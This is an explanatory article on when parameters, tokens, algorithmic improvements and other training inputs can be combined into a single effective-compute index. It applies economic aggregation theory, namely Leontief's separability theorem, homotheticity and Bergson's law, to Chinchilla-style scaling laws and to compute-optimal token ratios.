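# When several AI training inputs can be combined into one effective-compute index

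## The training inputs and what a single index claims

Effective compute is a single number that stands for everything that goes into training an artificial intelligence (AI) model: the arithmetic the computers perform, the data, and the quality of the training methods. Forecasters extrapolate it to predict how capable future models will be. It is what economists call an index, a number calculated from several inputs and used in their place. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, economists worked out when such a replacement loses nothing. Their two main conditions, weak separability and homotheticity, restrict how the inputs may trade off against one another.

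### How developers train a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parameters start random and are adjusted during pretraining. The computer goes through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Modern training runs do this for trillions of tokens.

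A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, so developers train it further. One later stage is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a program can score. The model writes several attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the correct attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for building models that reason at length before they answer.

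RL used to take up a small share of training compute. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* quotes an estimate that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that RL compute then grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3. RL compute includes both generating the attempts and learning from them. After training ends, developers and users can also use compute, called the inference budget, to let the finished model reason for longer or try repeatedly.

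### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. Here it is a total over the whole training run and has nothing to do with speed. For pretraining there is a simple estimate, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived from the structure of the model. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so four more. With N parameters and D tokens, pretraining compute C is therefore

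C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The estimate leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, mainly the operations that compare tokens with one another, which increase with the length of the text. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Very different training runs can have similar compute totals. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Pretraining compute is an index of two inputs, parameters and tokens, even before any adjustment for better methods.

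### Scaling laws, loss and benchmark scores

Researchers judge pretraining by the loss, which measures prediction error on text the model has not seen. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. The reported figure is the average over many tokens.

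A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the inputs. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of each input as long as the other inputs are not limiting performance. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by only about 5%, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can use such curves to predict the result of a large run from smaller ones.

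Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the work that produced Chinchilla, fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 is the floor, the loss that no amount of scaling removes because the text itself is unpredictable. The loss above the floor is the reducible loss. The powers 0.34 and 0.28 are the scaling exponents, which determine how fast each part of the reducible loss shrinks as its input grows.

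People who use models care less about loss than about what the models can do, which is measured with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the share solved. Benchmark scores can change much more abruptly than loss. If an answer is ten tokens long and counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time solves about 0.1% of problems. At 80% per token it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a dispute in which some researchers reported abilities that appear suddenly at a certain scale, and others replied that all-or-nothing scoring produced the jump. Larger models also do worse on some tasks, for instance when the examples in the question suggest a misleading pattern. The "result" of a training run is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

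### Production functions and exchange rates

In economics, a production function gives the best result obtainable from each combination of inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capability as the output of such a function, with training compute and algorithmic efficiency among the inputs.

With two inputs, the function can be pictured as a landscape where distance east is the number of parameters, distance north is the number of tokens, and height is the quality of the resulting model. Each contour line joins the runs that produce equally good models. Economists call this line an isoquant. Its slope at any point is the exchange rate between the inputs (the marginal rate of substitution), which is how much of one input replaces a small amount of the other without changing the model's quality.

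Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the same loss for a model with half the parameters trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens, or a quarter of the parameters and 5.2 trillion tokens. One parameter is worth about 12 tokens at the starting point and about 60 after the first halving, because parameters have become the scarce input. These exchange rates come from applying the economic definition to the fitted formula and are not figures Hoffmann and colleagues report. Below roughly 3 billion parameters, no number of tokens is enough to reach the same loss.

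A curve of equal output is different from a curve of equal compute, because every FLOP budget allows many combinations of parameters and tokens, and most of them waste some of the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes for various lengths of time and picked the size with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. A statement such as "this much compute gives this loss" holds only if the developer has chosen the best split between parameters and tokens.

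### Translating better methods into compute

Parameters and tokens have natural units, but algorithms and the benchmarks that show their benefits do not. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. They therefore held performance fixed and measured how much less compute a new method needs to reach it.

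*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. It measures the performance of a model trained with compute C by the old method and of one trained with the same C plus the improvement, then estimates the compute C′ at which the old method would have matched the improved model. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5. The old model must have the best split of parameters and tokens at each scale, since otherwise part of the measured gain would only reflect a badly planned baseline.

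Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not mean that an improvement is as useful overall as five times the compute, and that the figure also depends on the family of models used for comparison. In their survey, the techniques OpenAI used to train InstructGPT to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on instruction following and no gain on many other language tests.

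The gain from a new method may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's performance at compute C. A single multiplier fully describes the gain only if f is the same at every scale. Otherwise, it gives the gain at one particular scale.

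A model's effective compute is the amount of compute that a reference recipe, meaning a full set of algorithmic choices, would need to match it. For a model trained with a better recipe, effective compute is the actual FLOP count multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. In its summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, OpenAI compared this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, because a FLOP in 2019 could accomplish more than a FLOP in 2012.

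### From image classifiers to forecasts

Hernandez and Brown's evidence came from image recognition. They trained a series of neural network designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the modern interest in neural networks. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law at its historical pace would have given an 11-fold gain from hardware. The measurement was somewhat sensitive to training details. Smoothing the schedule that controls the size of the training steps, a minor change, often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

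"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that effective compute grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. It multiplies a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used in the largest training runs by a 25-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency at AlexNet's level of accuracy. Later forecasts rely on this step. The paper calls this part more speculative than the rest, with good reason, because the 25 comes from small runs aimed at an old level of accuracy, while the 300,000 comes from the largest runs of the day. It defends the estimate by arguing that 25 is probably too low, since efficiency in machine translation rose 61-fold in three years and the method gives no credit for advances that first made a capability possible.

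Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, replaced the single comparison with a statistical fit. They estimated how much performance improves with each year and how much with additional compute, and found that about nine months of progress in methods improves performance as much as doubling compute does. Their equation multiplies a term for the year by a term for compute, so they assumed that the two combine as a product.

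By 2026 this multiplication had become routine. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year, or ten billion-fold over a decade if the trends hold. They warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. The algorithmic factor is especially uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Multiplying that by the lowest and highest algorithmic estimates gives annual growth in effective compute of about 15-fold and 300-fold.

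Cunningham and colleagues express the underlying assumption as a formula in which capability depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T only through their product, A × T. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency therefore raises capability exactly as much as a 1% increase in compute. They need this assumption because they use the effect of compute on capability, which is comparatively well measured, to estimate the effect of algorithms, which is not. They also note evidence that the gain from better algorithms varies with scale, in which case the two effects can differ.

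Suppose one developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the reference recipe, and another uses 10²⁴ FLOP with a recipe whose compute-equivalent gain is 10. Both runs have an effective compute of 10²⁵, and by construction they perform equally on the test and at the scale used to measure the gain. A forecaster who keeps only the index makes the much broader assumption that any two training runs with the same index value are interchangeable, however their inputs differ.

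## The conditions for replacing several inputs with one index

Suppose a factory uses two kinds of machine, in quantities x1 and x2, together with an amount of labor x3, and its output is F(x1, x2, x3). The owner would like to stop tracking the two kinds of machine and record a single quantity of machinery, h, calculated from x1 and x2. This loses nothing if h and the amount of labor are enough to work out the output, that is, if there are functions G and h such that

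F(x1, x2, x3) = G(h(x1, x2), x3)

for every combination of inputs. In a training run, x1 and x2 might be parameters and tokens, and x3 might be something the index leaves out, such as RL compute.

### Leontief's theorem

Leontief gave the exact condition in two 1947 papers, *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* and a shorter one for mathematicians, *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables*. The index h exists if and only if the exchange rate between x1 and x2 does not depend on x3, a condition economists call weak separability. The theorem applies to smooth production functions in which more of any input gives more output. In *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, a survey of the theory, Brown (1980) says that one of the theorem's main advantages is that it allows any returns to scale, so doubling every input may exactly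 double output, more than double it, or less than double it.

One direction of the proof is short. If the machines affect output only through h, an owner who gives up a little x1 can keep output unchanged by adding just enough x2 to bring h back to its old value. Labor does not enter that calculation, so the exchange rate between x1 and x2 cannot depend on it.

For the converse, we fix labor at some level and draw the contour map of output for the two kinds of machine. The slope of the contour lines is the exchange rate between the machines. If that rate does not depend on labor, a map drawn for any other amount of labor has the same slopes and therefore the same lines, though each line now represents a different output. We number the lines in order and call the number h. Two combinations of machines on the same line give equal output at every level of labor, so h and labor, x3, together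 determine output. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* builds h by picking a reference value of x3 and numbering each line with the output at that value. Any reference value works, since a different one only renumbers the same lines.

The function (x1 + 2·x2)·x3, where x1 and x2 count two kinds of machine and x3 is labor, passes the test with the index x1 + 2·x2, because one machine of the second kind does the work of two of the first at any level of labor. The function x1·x3 + x2 fails because a machine of the first kind is worth x3 machines of the second, which changes with labor. With one unit of labor, four machines of either kind produce 4. With three units, four machines of the first kind produce 12, while four of the second still produce 4. An index that rates these two sets of machines as equal is therefore right only with one unit of labor.

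Brown gives a numerical example in which the condition holds. With ten units of labor, a factory can make 100 units of output using either three machines of the first kind and one of the second, or two of the first and three of the second. With twenty units of labor, either mix yields 200, so the added labor doesn't change how the two mixes compare.

In Bergstrom's counterexample, a commuter would rather have a car than a bicycle if ten gallons of gasoline are available each week, but would rather have the bicycle if there is no gasoline. No "quantity of vehicles" calculated from cars and bicycles alone can describe both preferences. The same mathematics applies to a factory, with output in place of the consumer's satisfaction.

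Whether an index exists depends on which inputs are in the group. In x1·x3 + x2, the exchange rate between x1 and x3 is x3/x1, which does not involve x2. So x1 and x3 can be replaced by an index, their product, even though x1 and x2 cannot. Saying that some inputs can be combined is therefore incomplete without saying which inputs stay outside the group.

A sum with one term per input, such as u(x1) + v(x2) + w(x3), passes the test for every possible group, because the exchange rate between two inputs depends only on their own terms. Bergstrom cites a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu that gives the converse. When at least three inputs matter, every group is separable only if some relabeling of the output turns the function into such a sum. In scaling laws, researchers often fit the loss as a constant plus one term per input, which assumes weak separability. A good fit is evidence for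 weak separability only if they also tried formulas in which the inputs interact.

### Solow's electricity generators

The condition became important to economists in a dispute about capital. In an article of 1953–54, the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson complained that students learn to write output as a function of labor and capital without asking what units capital is measured in. A country's capital consists of trucks, looms, office buildings and thousands of other things. *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"* (Felipe and McCombie, 2024) recounts how Robert Solow, whose growth model relies on a single quantity of capital, replied with Leontief's theorem. By that theorem, such a quantity exists only if the exchange rate between every pair of capital goods does not depend on labor.

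Solow thought the condition "will not often be even approximately satisfied in the real world". He expected it to hold for brick and wooden buildings, or for aluminum and steel fixtures. Brown remarks that each pair is the same good under two names. Solow expected the condition to fail for bulldozers and trucks, and even for one-ton and two-ton trucks. If every truck needs a driver, for example, two small trucks can replace a large one only when there is a spare driver.

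The exception Solow described is production in two stages. Suppose a firm owns two kinds of electricity generator. In the first stage, the generators alone produce electric power. In the second, workers use that power to make the final product. The workers get the same electricity whichever generators produced it, so the amount of labor cannot affect how many generators of one kind can replace one of the other. Generating capacity is then a valid index of the firm's capital.

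Training a language model also has stages, with pretraining before reinforcement learning, but that order alone doesn't give the pretraining inputs an index of Solow's kind. The generators pass on only electricity, whereas pretraining passes on a whole model with a particular size and particular knowledge. Its inputs would have such an index only if one number, such as the loss, captured everything about the pretrained model that matters later.

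Robinson thought Solow had missed the point. Economic statistics measure capital as a sum of money, and Robinson objected that this sum depends on prices and on the rate of profit, which the theory was supposed to explain. Felipe and McCombie consider the aggregation problem the more damaging criticism, though Robinson's side did not press it.

Another advantage was that economists could test it. In 2009, Wilson used data on individual firms to test whether exchange rates between kinds of capital were independent of labor and whether all kinds could be expressed in common units. Felipe and McCombie report that the results strongly rejected both conditions. High-tech equipment substituted for other high-tech equipment but complemented low-tech equipment. Software saved labor, while trucks and general-purpose machinery made labor more productive. These tests concern the inputs of a single firm.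 Combining firms that own different machines is a further problem, which Franklin Fisher studied from the 1960s onward.

### Homotheticity

An index can pass Leontief's test and still be a poor unit of measurement. In F = (x1 + x2²)·x3, the exchange rate between x1 and x2 does not depend on x3, so x1 + x2² is a valid index. Nine machines of the first kind and one of the second give an index of 10, and so do one of the first and three of the second. With ten times as many of each machine, the first combination (90 and 10) has an index of 190, while the second (10 and 30) has an index of 910. Two combinations that are equivalent at a small scale can therefore differ greatly at a larger one.

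Homotheticity rules this out. A function F is homothetic if

F = φ(h),

where φ is an increasing function and h is homogeneous of degree one, which means that multiplying every input by the same number multiplies h by that number. Ten times the inputs then always give ten times the index. Output itself need not rise tenfold, because φ can bend the scale in any way that preserves the order.

Lazzati's *Homogeneous and Homothetic Functions* gives two equivalent tests. First, if two combinations of inputs tie, they must still tie after both are scaled by the same factor. The function x1 + x2² failed this test. Second, for smooth functions, the exchange rates between inputs must stay constant along any straight line from the origin, so they may depend on the proportions of the inputs but not on their overall scale.

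Whether an index has degree one depends on how its contour lines are numbered. Pretraining compute, 6 × N × D, is homogeneous of degree two because it grows a hundredfold when parameters and tokens both grow tenfold. Its square root grows tenfold, so it has degree one, and it ranks all training runs in the same order. Lazzati points out more generally that homotheticity, unlike homogeneity, depends only on the contour lines and not on the numbers attached to them. For example, x1·x2 + 1 is not homogeneous of any degree, but it is homothetic because it has the same contour lines as x1·x2.

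If each input has a constant price, homotheticity also makes the best proportions the same for every budget. The cheapest way to reach a given output is the combination at which the exchange rate equals the ratio of the prices, and under homotheticity the exchange rate depends only on the proportions. The expansion path, the sequence of best combinations as the budget grows, is therefore a straight line from the origin.

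Pretraining compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the compute needed to add a parameter depends on the number of tokens. With compute held fixed, using 1% more parameters means using about 1% fewer tokens. Each added parameter therefore displaces about D/N tokens, where D is the number of tokens and N the number of parameters, and this rate depends only on the ratio of the two inputs. If the loss is homothetic in parameters and tokens, the best ratio is still the same at every level of compute, and a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times as many of each.

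Neither condition implies the other. In the function (x1 + x2²)·x3, the inputs x1 and x2 can be combined into the index x1 + x2², but this index is not homothetic. The function x1·x3 + x2² is homothetic, since multiplying all three inputs by ten multiplies its value by a hundred, but the exchange rate between x1 and x2 depends on x3, so they cannot be combined into one index.

### More than two groups

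In the 1950s, the economist Strotz described a household that first divides its income among broad categories such as food, clothing and housing, then spends each share without looking at the other categories again. An AI developer might similarly divide its money among pretraining, reinforcement learning and data before specialists decide how to use each share.

Weak separability is enough for the second step. If food is separable from everything else, the best way to spend the food budget depends only on food prices and the size of the budget. The first step is harder because the household would like to decide how much to spend on food using a single food price, rather than the price of every item in the shop.

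Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, worked out when this is possible. With only two groups, according to Brown, weak separability is enough to give each group an index. With more than two, each group's index must also be homogeneous of degree one, because otherwise a unit of the index has no definite price. If the index is homogeneous of degree one, the cheapest way to get ten units costs ten times as much as the cheapest way to get one, so every unit costs the same. If the best mix changes with the size of the purchase, the cost per unit changes too, and nobody can quote a price for food without knowing how much the household will buy.

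Gorman's full result has an exception, which Blackorby, Primont and Russell state precisely in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (1975). The groups' contributions may instead be added together, provided that each has the form ψ(y/Π) + A. Here y is the group's budget, Π is a price index for the group, ψ is an increasing function, and A depends on the group's prices but not on its budget. A therefore doesn't affect how the household should divide its total budget, and the household needs to know only Π for each group.

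Scaling laws are usually sums too, but the exception also requires a particular form within each group. A group whose inputs enter as powers with different exponents does not have that form, so homotheticity is still necessary for it.

### Bergson's law for power functions

For the power functions in scaling laws, homotheticity comes down to a comparison of exponents. Let the reducible loss be

a·x^-α + b·y^-β,

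with all four constants positive. A small increase in x reduces the loss at the rate αa·x^-(α+1), and a small increase in y reduces it at the rate βb·y^-(β+1). The amount of y that replaces one unit of x is the first rate divided by the second:

(αa / βb) × y^(β+1) / x^(α+1).

Multiplying both inputs by t multiplies the numerator of the exchange rate by t^(β+1) and the denominator by t^(α+1), so the exchange rate changes by a factor of t^(β−α). It stays the same for every t only if α = β, so the function is not homothetic if the exponents differ.

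Equal exponents are also sufficient. In that case

h = (a·x^-α + b·y^-α)^(-1/α)

is homogeneous of degree one, and the reducible loss is h^-α. The loss falls as h rises, so h ranks training runs from worst to best and doubles when both inputs double.

This is a special case of a theorem named after the economist Abram Bergson, which covers all sums with one term per input. Bergstrom outlines a proof. Let u(x) be the term for one input, u′ its slope and u″ the rate at which the slope changes. If exchange rates do not change with scale, the quantity x·u″(x)/u′(x) must be the same for every input. Changing one input leaves the quantity for the others unchanged, so the shared value must be a constant c. The functions that satisfy this are multiples of x^(c+1) or, if c = −1, multiples of the logarithm of x. For the term a·x^-α, the constant is −(α+1), so again the exponents must match.

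The logarithmic case covers products, because a·ln x + b·ln y is the logarithm of x^a·y^b. Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency times training compute, which is a product and therefore homothetic.

A difference between exponents matters little over a narrow range of inputs. If the exponents differ by 0.1, increasing both inputs tenfold changes the exchange rate between them by about 26%, and a thousandfold increase changes it by a factor of two. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. Because these differ, Bergson's law implies that their formula is not exactly homothetic, though they did not apply the law themselves.

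### Why some index always exists

Even if all these conditions fail, some kind of index still exists as long as there is only one measure of success and no input is left out. The production function is itself such an index, because it combines every input into one number. Leontief's theorem imposes no restriction in this case, because there is no input x3 outside the group.

Effective compute assigns the same number to every combination of inputs that gives the same performance. That number is the amount of compute the reference recipe needs to match that performance. It exists whenever the reference recipe can reach that level, whatever the shape of the production function, so being able to assign it is not evidence that compute, data and algorithms combine in a simple way.

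Consumer theory has a similar empty result. Any well-behaved preferences allow a rule that gives spending on each category as a function of total income and the price of every good. Blackorby and colleagues point out that such a rule has no testable consequences, since one can always work out the household's purchases of every good first and then add up the spending in each category. An effective-compute figure calculated from a finished model's test score has the same weakness, because it restates the score in different units.

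### Four demands on effective compute

Forecasters and regulators want to calculate the index from the inputs and use it where nobody has yet measured performance. This requires more assumptions than using the index only as a label, and each of them could be false.

The index should be independent of the inputs it omits. If it covers only pretraining, the exchange rates among parameters, tokens and other pretraining inputs must be the same regardless of RL compute or inference budget. The omitted inputs can still matter, because in G(h, x3) two models with the same h can perform very differently if x3 differs. Weak separability guarantees only that h correctly summarizes the inputs it covers. For a rule to treat h as a measure of capability, the omitted inputs must also have little effect, or rise and fall with h.

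A tenfold increase in the index should be the same kind of step at any scale. Genewein and colleagues forecast tenfold growth each year, compounded over a decade, which treats the first and last tenfold increases as equivalent. For an index built from physical inputs, this requires homotheticity, meaning that the exchange rates between inputs depend only on their proportions and not on the total scale. Without it, exchange rates measured in today's training runs will be wrong for much larger ones, and the best proportions will change as budgets grow.

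The same index should also work for every task. Each benchmark has its own production function, and one index h works for all of them only if each function can be written as φ(h), where φ can differ between benchmarks but h is shared. Scores may then rise quickly on one benchmark and slowly on another, but two training runs that score the same on one benchmark must score the same on all of them. This is Leontief's condition with the choice of task in place of x3. Training methods can depart far from this condition. The InstructGPT techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey, for example, helped enormously on one kind of test and not at all on many others.

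Finally, the multiplier for algorithms should not change with scale. If a recipe has the multiplier m, its performance at compute C must be φ(m × C), with the same φ for every recipe. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, all the recipes then have curves of the same shape, and a better recipe shifts the curve left by a fixed distance. In Gundlach and colleagues' notation, f(C) is then a constant.

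## Parameters and tokens: when pretraining compute is enough

Gopher and Chinchilla used similar amounts of pretraining compute, but Chinchilla was clearly better. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (N) and was trained on almost five times as many tokens (D). It also used a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, so the differences in N and D may not explain the whole gap. Even so, 6 × N × D cannot rank every pair of models. It works as an index only because developers choose N and D together.

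### The exchange rate in the Chinchilla law

The formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla law, has the general form

L = E + A·N^-α + B·D^-β,

where E is the floor and the other two terms are the reducible loss. The exchange rate for power functions, derived earlier, then gives the number of tokens that one parameter replaces:

(αA·N^-α / βB·D^-β) × D/N.

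When parameters and tokens are the only inputs, weak separability holds trivially, so the remaining condition to check is homotheticity. By Bergson's law, this requires α = β.

The published 2022 exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, fail this test because a parameter becomes worth about 13% fewer tokens when both inputs grow tenfold. But those exponents came from a faulty fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the same formula and obtained exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for tokens.

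Two errors explain the difference. The published exponents were rounded, and rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set of 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting software stopped before it found the best values, as the original team later confirmed. The same fault produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

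With the new exponents, a tenfold increase in both inputs makes a parameter worth about 4% more tokens, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The quantity β/(α+β) equals one half exactly when the exponents match, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. They do not discuss homotheticity, but their estimate is compatible with it.

The refit also changes how many tokens one parameter is worth at Chinchilla's size, from about 12 under the rounded 2022 formula to about 21.

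### Why the best split leaves only one number

With a fixed compute budget, each added parameter displaces D/N tokens. The split is best when a parameter is worth exactly the tokens it displaces, which means that the bracket in the exchange rate equals one:

αA·N^-α = βB·D^-β.

At that point, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would reduce the loss equally. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the best inputs for each budget:

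N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The same condition makes the data term α/β times as large as the parameter term, so the reducible loss is (1 + α/β)·A·N^-α. Since N is now a power of C, the loss depends on compute alone:

L = E + K·C^(-αβ/(α+β)),

where K is a constant. The exponent is about 0.155 with the unrounded 2022 values and 0.178 with the refit, so ten times the compute reduces the reducible loss by 30% or 34%.

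None of these steps required α = β. Compute can therefore stand in for both inputs even if the law is not homothetic, as long as developers choose the best split. On a plot of parameters against tokens, each curve of equal compute touches a curve of equal loss at one point, the best split, and the expansion path runs through all these points. Compute ranks models correctly along this path, but a run off the path can have a higher loss than one that used less compute.

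Developers don't even have to choose the best split, as long as they all follow the same rule. If everyone trains on 100 tokens per parameter, the compute budget still determines both inputs, and so the loss. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sorting training runs into 14 groups by tokens-per-parameter ratio, from 1.8 to 158. In each group, it fitted a power law in compute to the runs that used less compute, then predicted the loss of the eight that used the most. The predictions were off by 1% on average. But each group had its own curve, so compute predicts the loss only if the rule is known.

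Compute must also be defined the same way throughout. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) proposes counting the arithmetic that a standard version of the model would need, however engineers carry it out. If the definition of C changed with low-precision arithmetic or skipped operations, every engineering improvement would move the curve.

The argument also needs a best split to exist. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned small models that match search queries to documents, using 35 combinations of model size and amount of data. A product of two powers fitted the loss better than a sum. A product is homothetic, but this one has no best split between the two inputs. They estimate that compute used for a larger model reduces the loss about 1.46 times as efficiently as compute used for more data, and in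 a product this advantage does not shrink as the model grows. Taken literally, the formula favors the largest available model at every compute budget. In the Chinchilla law, by contrast, whichever input a developer neglects comes to dominate the loss, so the best split lies between the extremes.

### How the best ratio drifts

Dividing the best D by the best N shows how the tokens-per-parameter ratio should change with the budget. It is proportional to

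C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

As *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also notes, parameters and tokens grow at the same rate only if their exponents are equal. Over four orders of magnitude of compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by a factor of about 2.4 with the published 2022 exponents, or 2.2 with the unrounded ones. With the refit, it falls by about a fifth.

Besiroglu and colleagues also calculate that the best ratio is roughly 70 tokens per parameter under the 2022 formula but about 20 under their refit. The refit deserves more weight here, because Hoffmann and colleagues themselves found a ratio of 20 by two methods that did not use the formula, and they chose that ratio for Chinchilla. In one of those methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and looked for the lowest loss. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens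 as C^0.51, so the best ratio barely changed as compute grew.

Part of the remaining uncertainty is about what counts as a parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three possible counts for the original models, differing by up to 15%. All three gave a best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter, which fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

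Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio vary with budget, because the addition is proportionally larger for small models. Over the range they tried, it moved the fitted α from 0.20 to 0.48. Including or excluding the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into numbers, is a similar change. They cite an earlier study in which including them raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. Whether the law looks homothetic can therefore depend on which parameters are counted.

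The drift can be much larger for models that handle more than text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares published fits, including one for a multimodal model whose data exponent is 1.91 times its parameter exponent. With that figure, the formula above implies that the best ratio falls about 18-fold over four orders of magnitude of compute. Compute would still be a valid index for developers who adjusted the ratio accordingly, but anyone who kept the ratio that was best for small runs would no longer be using the best ratio at larger scales.

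### Overtraining and other departures from the path

The cost of a different ratio has a simple form when the two exponents are equal. Call their common value γ. At the best split, the parameter term and the data term are then the same size. Suppose a developer keeps the same compute but uses k times the best ratio, which means √k times the tokens and 1/√k times the parameters. The parameter term grows by k^(γ/2) and the data term shrinks by the same factor, so the reducible loss is higher by

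(k^(γ/2) + k^(-γ/2)) / 2 = cosh(γ·ln k / 2),

where cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, is the standard name for this average. On the best path, the reducible loss falls as C^(-γ/2). A well-split run would therefore reach the same loss with only a share

cosh(γ·ln k / 2)^(-2/γ)

of the compute. This is the effective share. With γ = 0.36, close to both exponents in the refit, it is 96% at twice the best ratio, 63% at ten times and 18% at a hundred times. The shares are the same for ratios that are too low by these factors.

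Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter, when the best ratio was close to 20. The formula implies that only about half of its compute was effective, so Gopher performed like a model trained at the best ratio with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.0 × 10²³. An index that corrects for this ratio therefore rates Chinchilla well above Gopher, which matches the test results.

Small errors in the split between parameters and tokens waste little compute because the loss is nearly flat around the best split. Czech and colleagues measured this waste, which they call deadweight compute loss, using data from Meta's Llama 3 models. The common method of fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this would waste 6.5% of the compute. The formula above gives about 8%, since 60%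 more tokens and correspondingly fewer parameters makes the ratio of tokens to parameters about 2.6 times the best one.

Many developers deliberately depart from the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. A smaller model needs less arithmetic for every token it processes or generates after training, so a company that expects heavy use may train a small model on far more tokens than that split would require. Researchers call this overtraining. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same trade-off as moving along the line of equal training compute, away from the lowest-loss point and toward a model that takes less compute to run.

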